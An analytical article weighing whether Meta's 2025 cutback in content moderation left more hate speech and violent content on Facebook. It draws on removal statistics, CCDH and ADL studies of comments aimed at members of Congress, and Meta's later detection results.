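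Judging whether more hate stayed online requires looking at what Meta stopped removing. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. If 10–20% of the 17.8 million removals that no longer happened would have been mistakes, Meta spared roughly 2–4 million harmless items and left up 14–16 million that broke its old rules. This estimate assumes that people posted much the same things in both periods. It would overstate the amount of rule-breaking content left up if the discontinued systems had made mistakes much more often than average.

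Meta told WIRED that the prevalence of hate speech had remained stable throughout 2025. But Meta counts only content that breaks its current rules, and it had just narrowed those rules. Users could see more speech that the old rules banned without any rise in the official figure. An average over all of Facebook can also hide a surge in hate speech against a few targets.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, looked for such a surge by using language models to classify nearly eight million comments directed at 100 members of the US Congress. The first three columns below use figures from Ynetnews, and the last adjusts for growth in the total number of comments.

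| Comments | Six months before | Six months after | Increase in number | Increase in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times | – |
| Hateful | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | None |

The growth in total comments accounts for nearly half of the increase in hateful comments and all of the increase in bullying. Meta had also begun recommending more political content, and a new president had taken office, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of weaker enforcement. The classification was about 79% accurate, which leaves room for error when so few comments are hateful. Still, the share of comments containing hate or threats rose, which is consistent with weaker enforcement. For a politician who reads her comments, the number of threats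 matters more than their share, and that number rose to about four times its earlier level.

Other studies point the same way but do not establish the cause. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, examined 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. According to The Jerusalem Post, both hateful and other comments became more frequent from early February 2025. JNS reports that Meta called the method flawed and said its old rules would have allowed all but one of the examples cited. If so, the examples are poor evidence that Meta's enforcement failed, but they were no less abusive to the people who received them. 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* reports that most of 7,000 surveyed users from protected groups felt less safe on Meta's platforms. The organisations behind that survey oppose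 the policy change, and feelings of safety do not measure how much hate was missed, though they do matter when people decide whether to keep posting.

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from Meta, which acknowledged in August 2025 that its efforts to reduce mistakes had made violent images more common on Facebook. Later results show that the trade-off is not fixed. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta adjusted its detection technology, and the share of Facebook views that went to violent content fell from just under 0.20% to about 0.16%. The rate of mistakes stayed level apart from a brief bug. In the first half of 2026, Meta used language models to find nudity it had been missing, which reduced the share of views that went to nudity from about 0.10% to 0.08%, while overall precision stayed at around 91%.

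Reducing false positives does not necessarily increase missed violations, although it did for violent images when Meta first cut back enforcement. Meta's figures cannot show whether the same happened with hate speech, because the company changed its rules and its enforcement at the same time. GLAAD and its partners have asked for an independent review. Reviewers could take random samples of posts from before and after January 2025, including removed ones, and judge each post under both the old and new rules. They could then separate the hate that Meta chose to allow from the hate it failed to catch, and count the harmless posts that stayed up because of the change.
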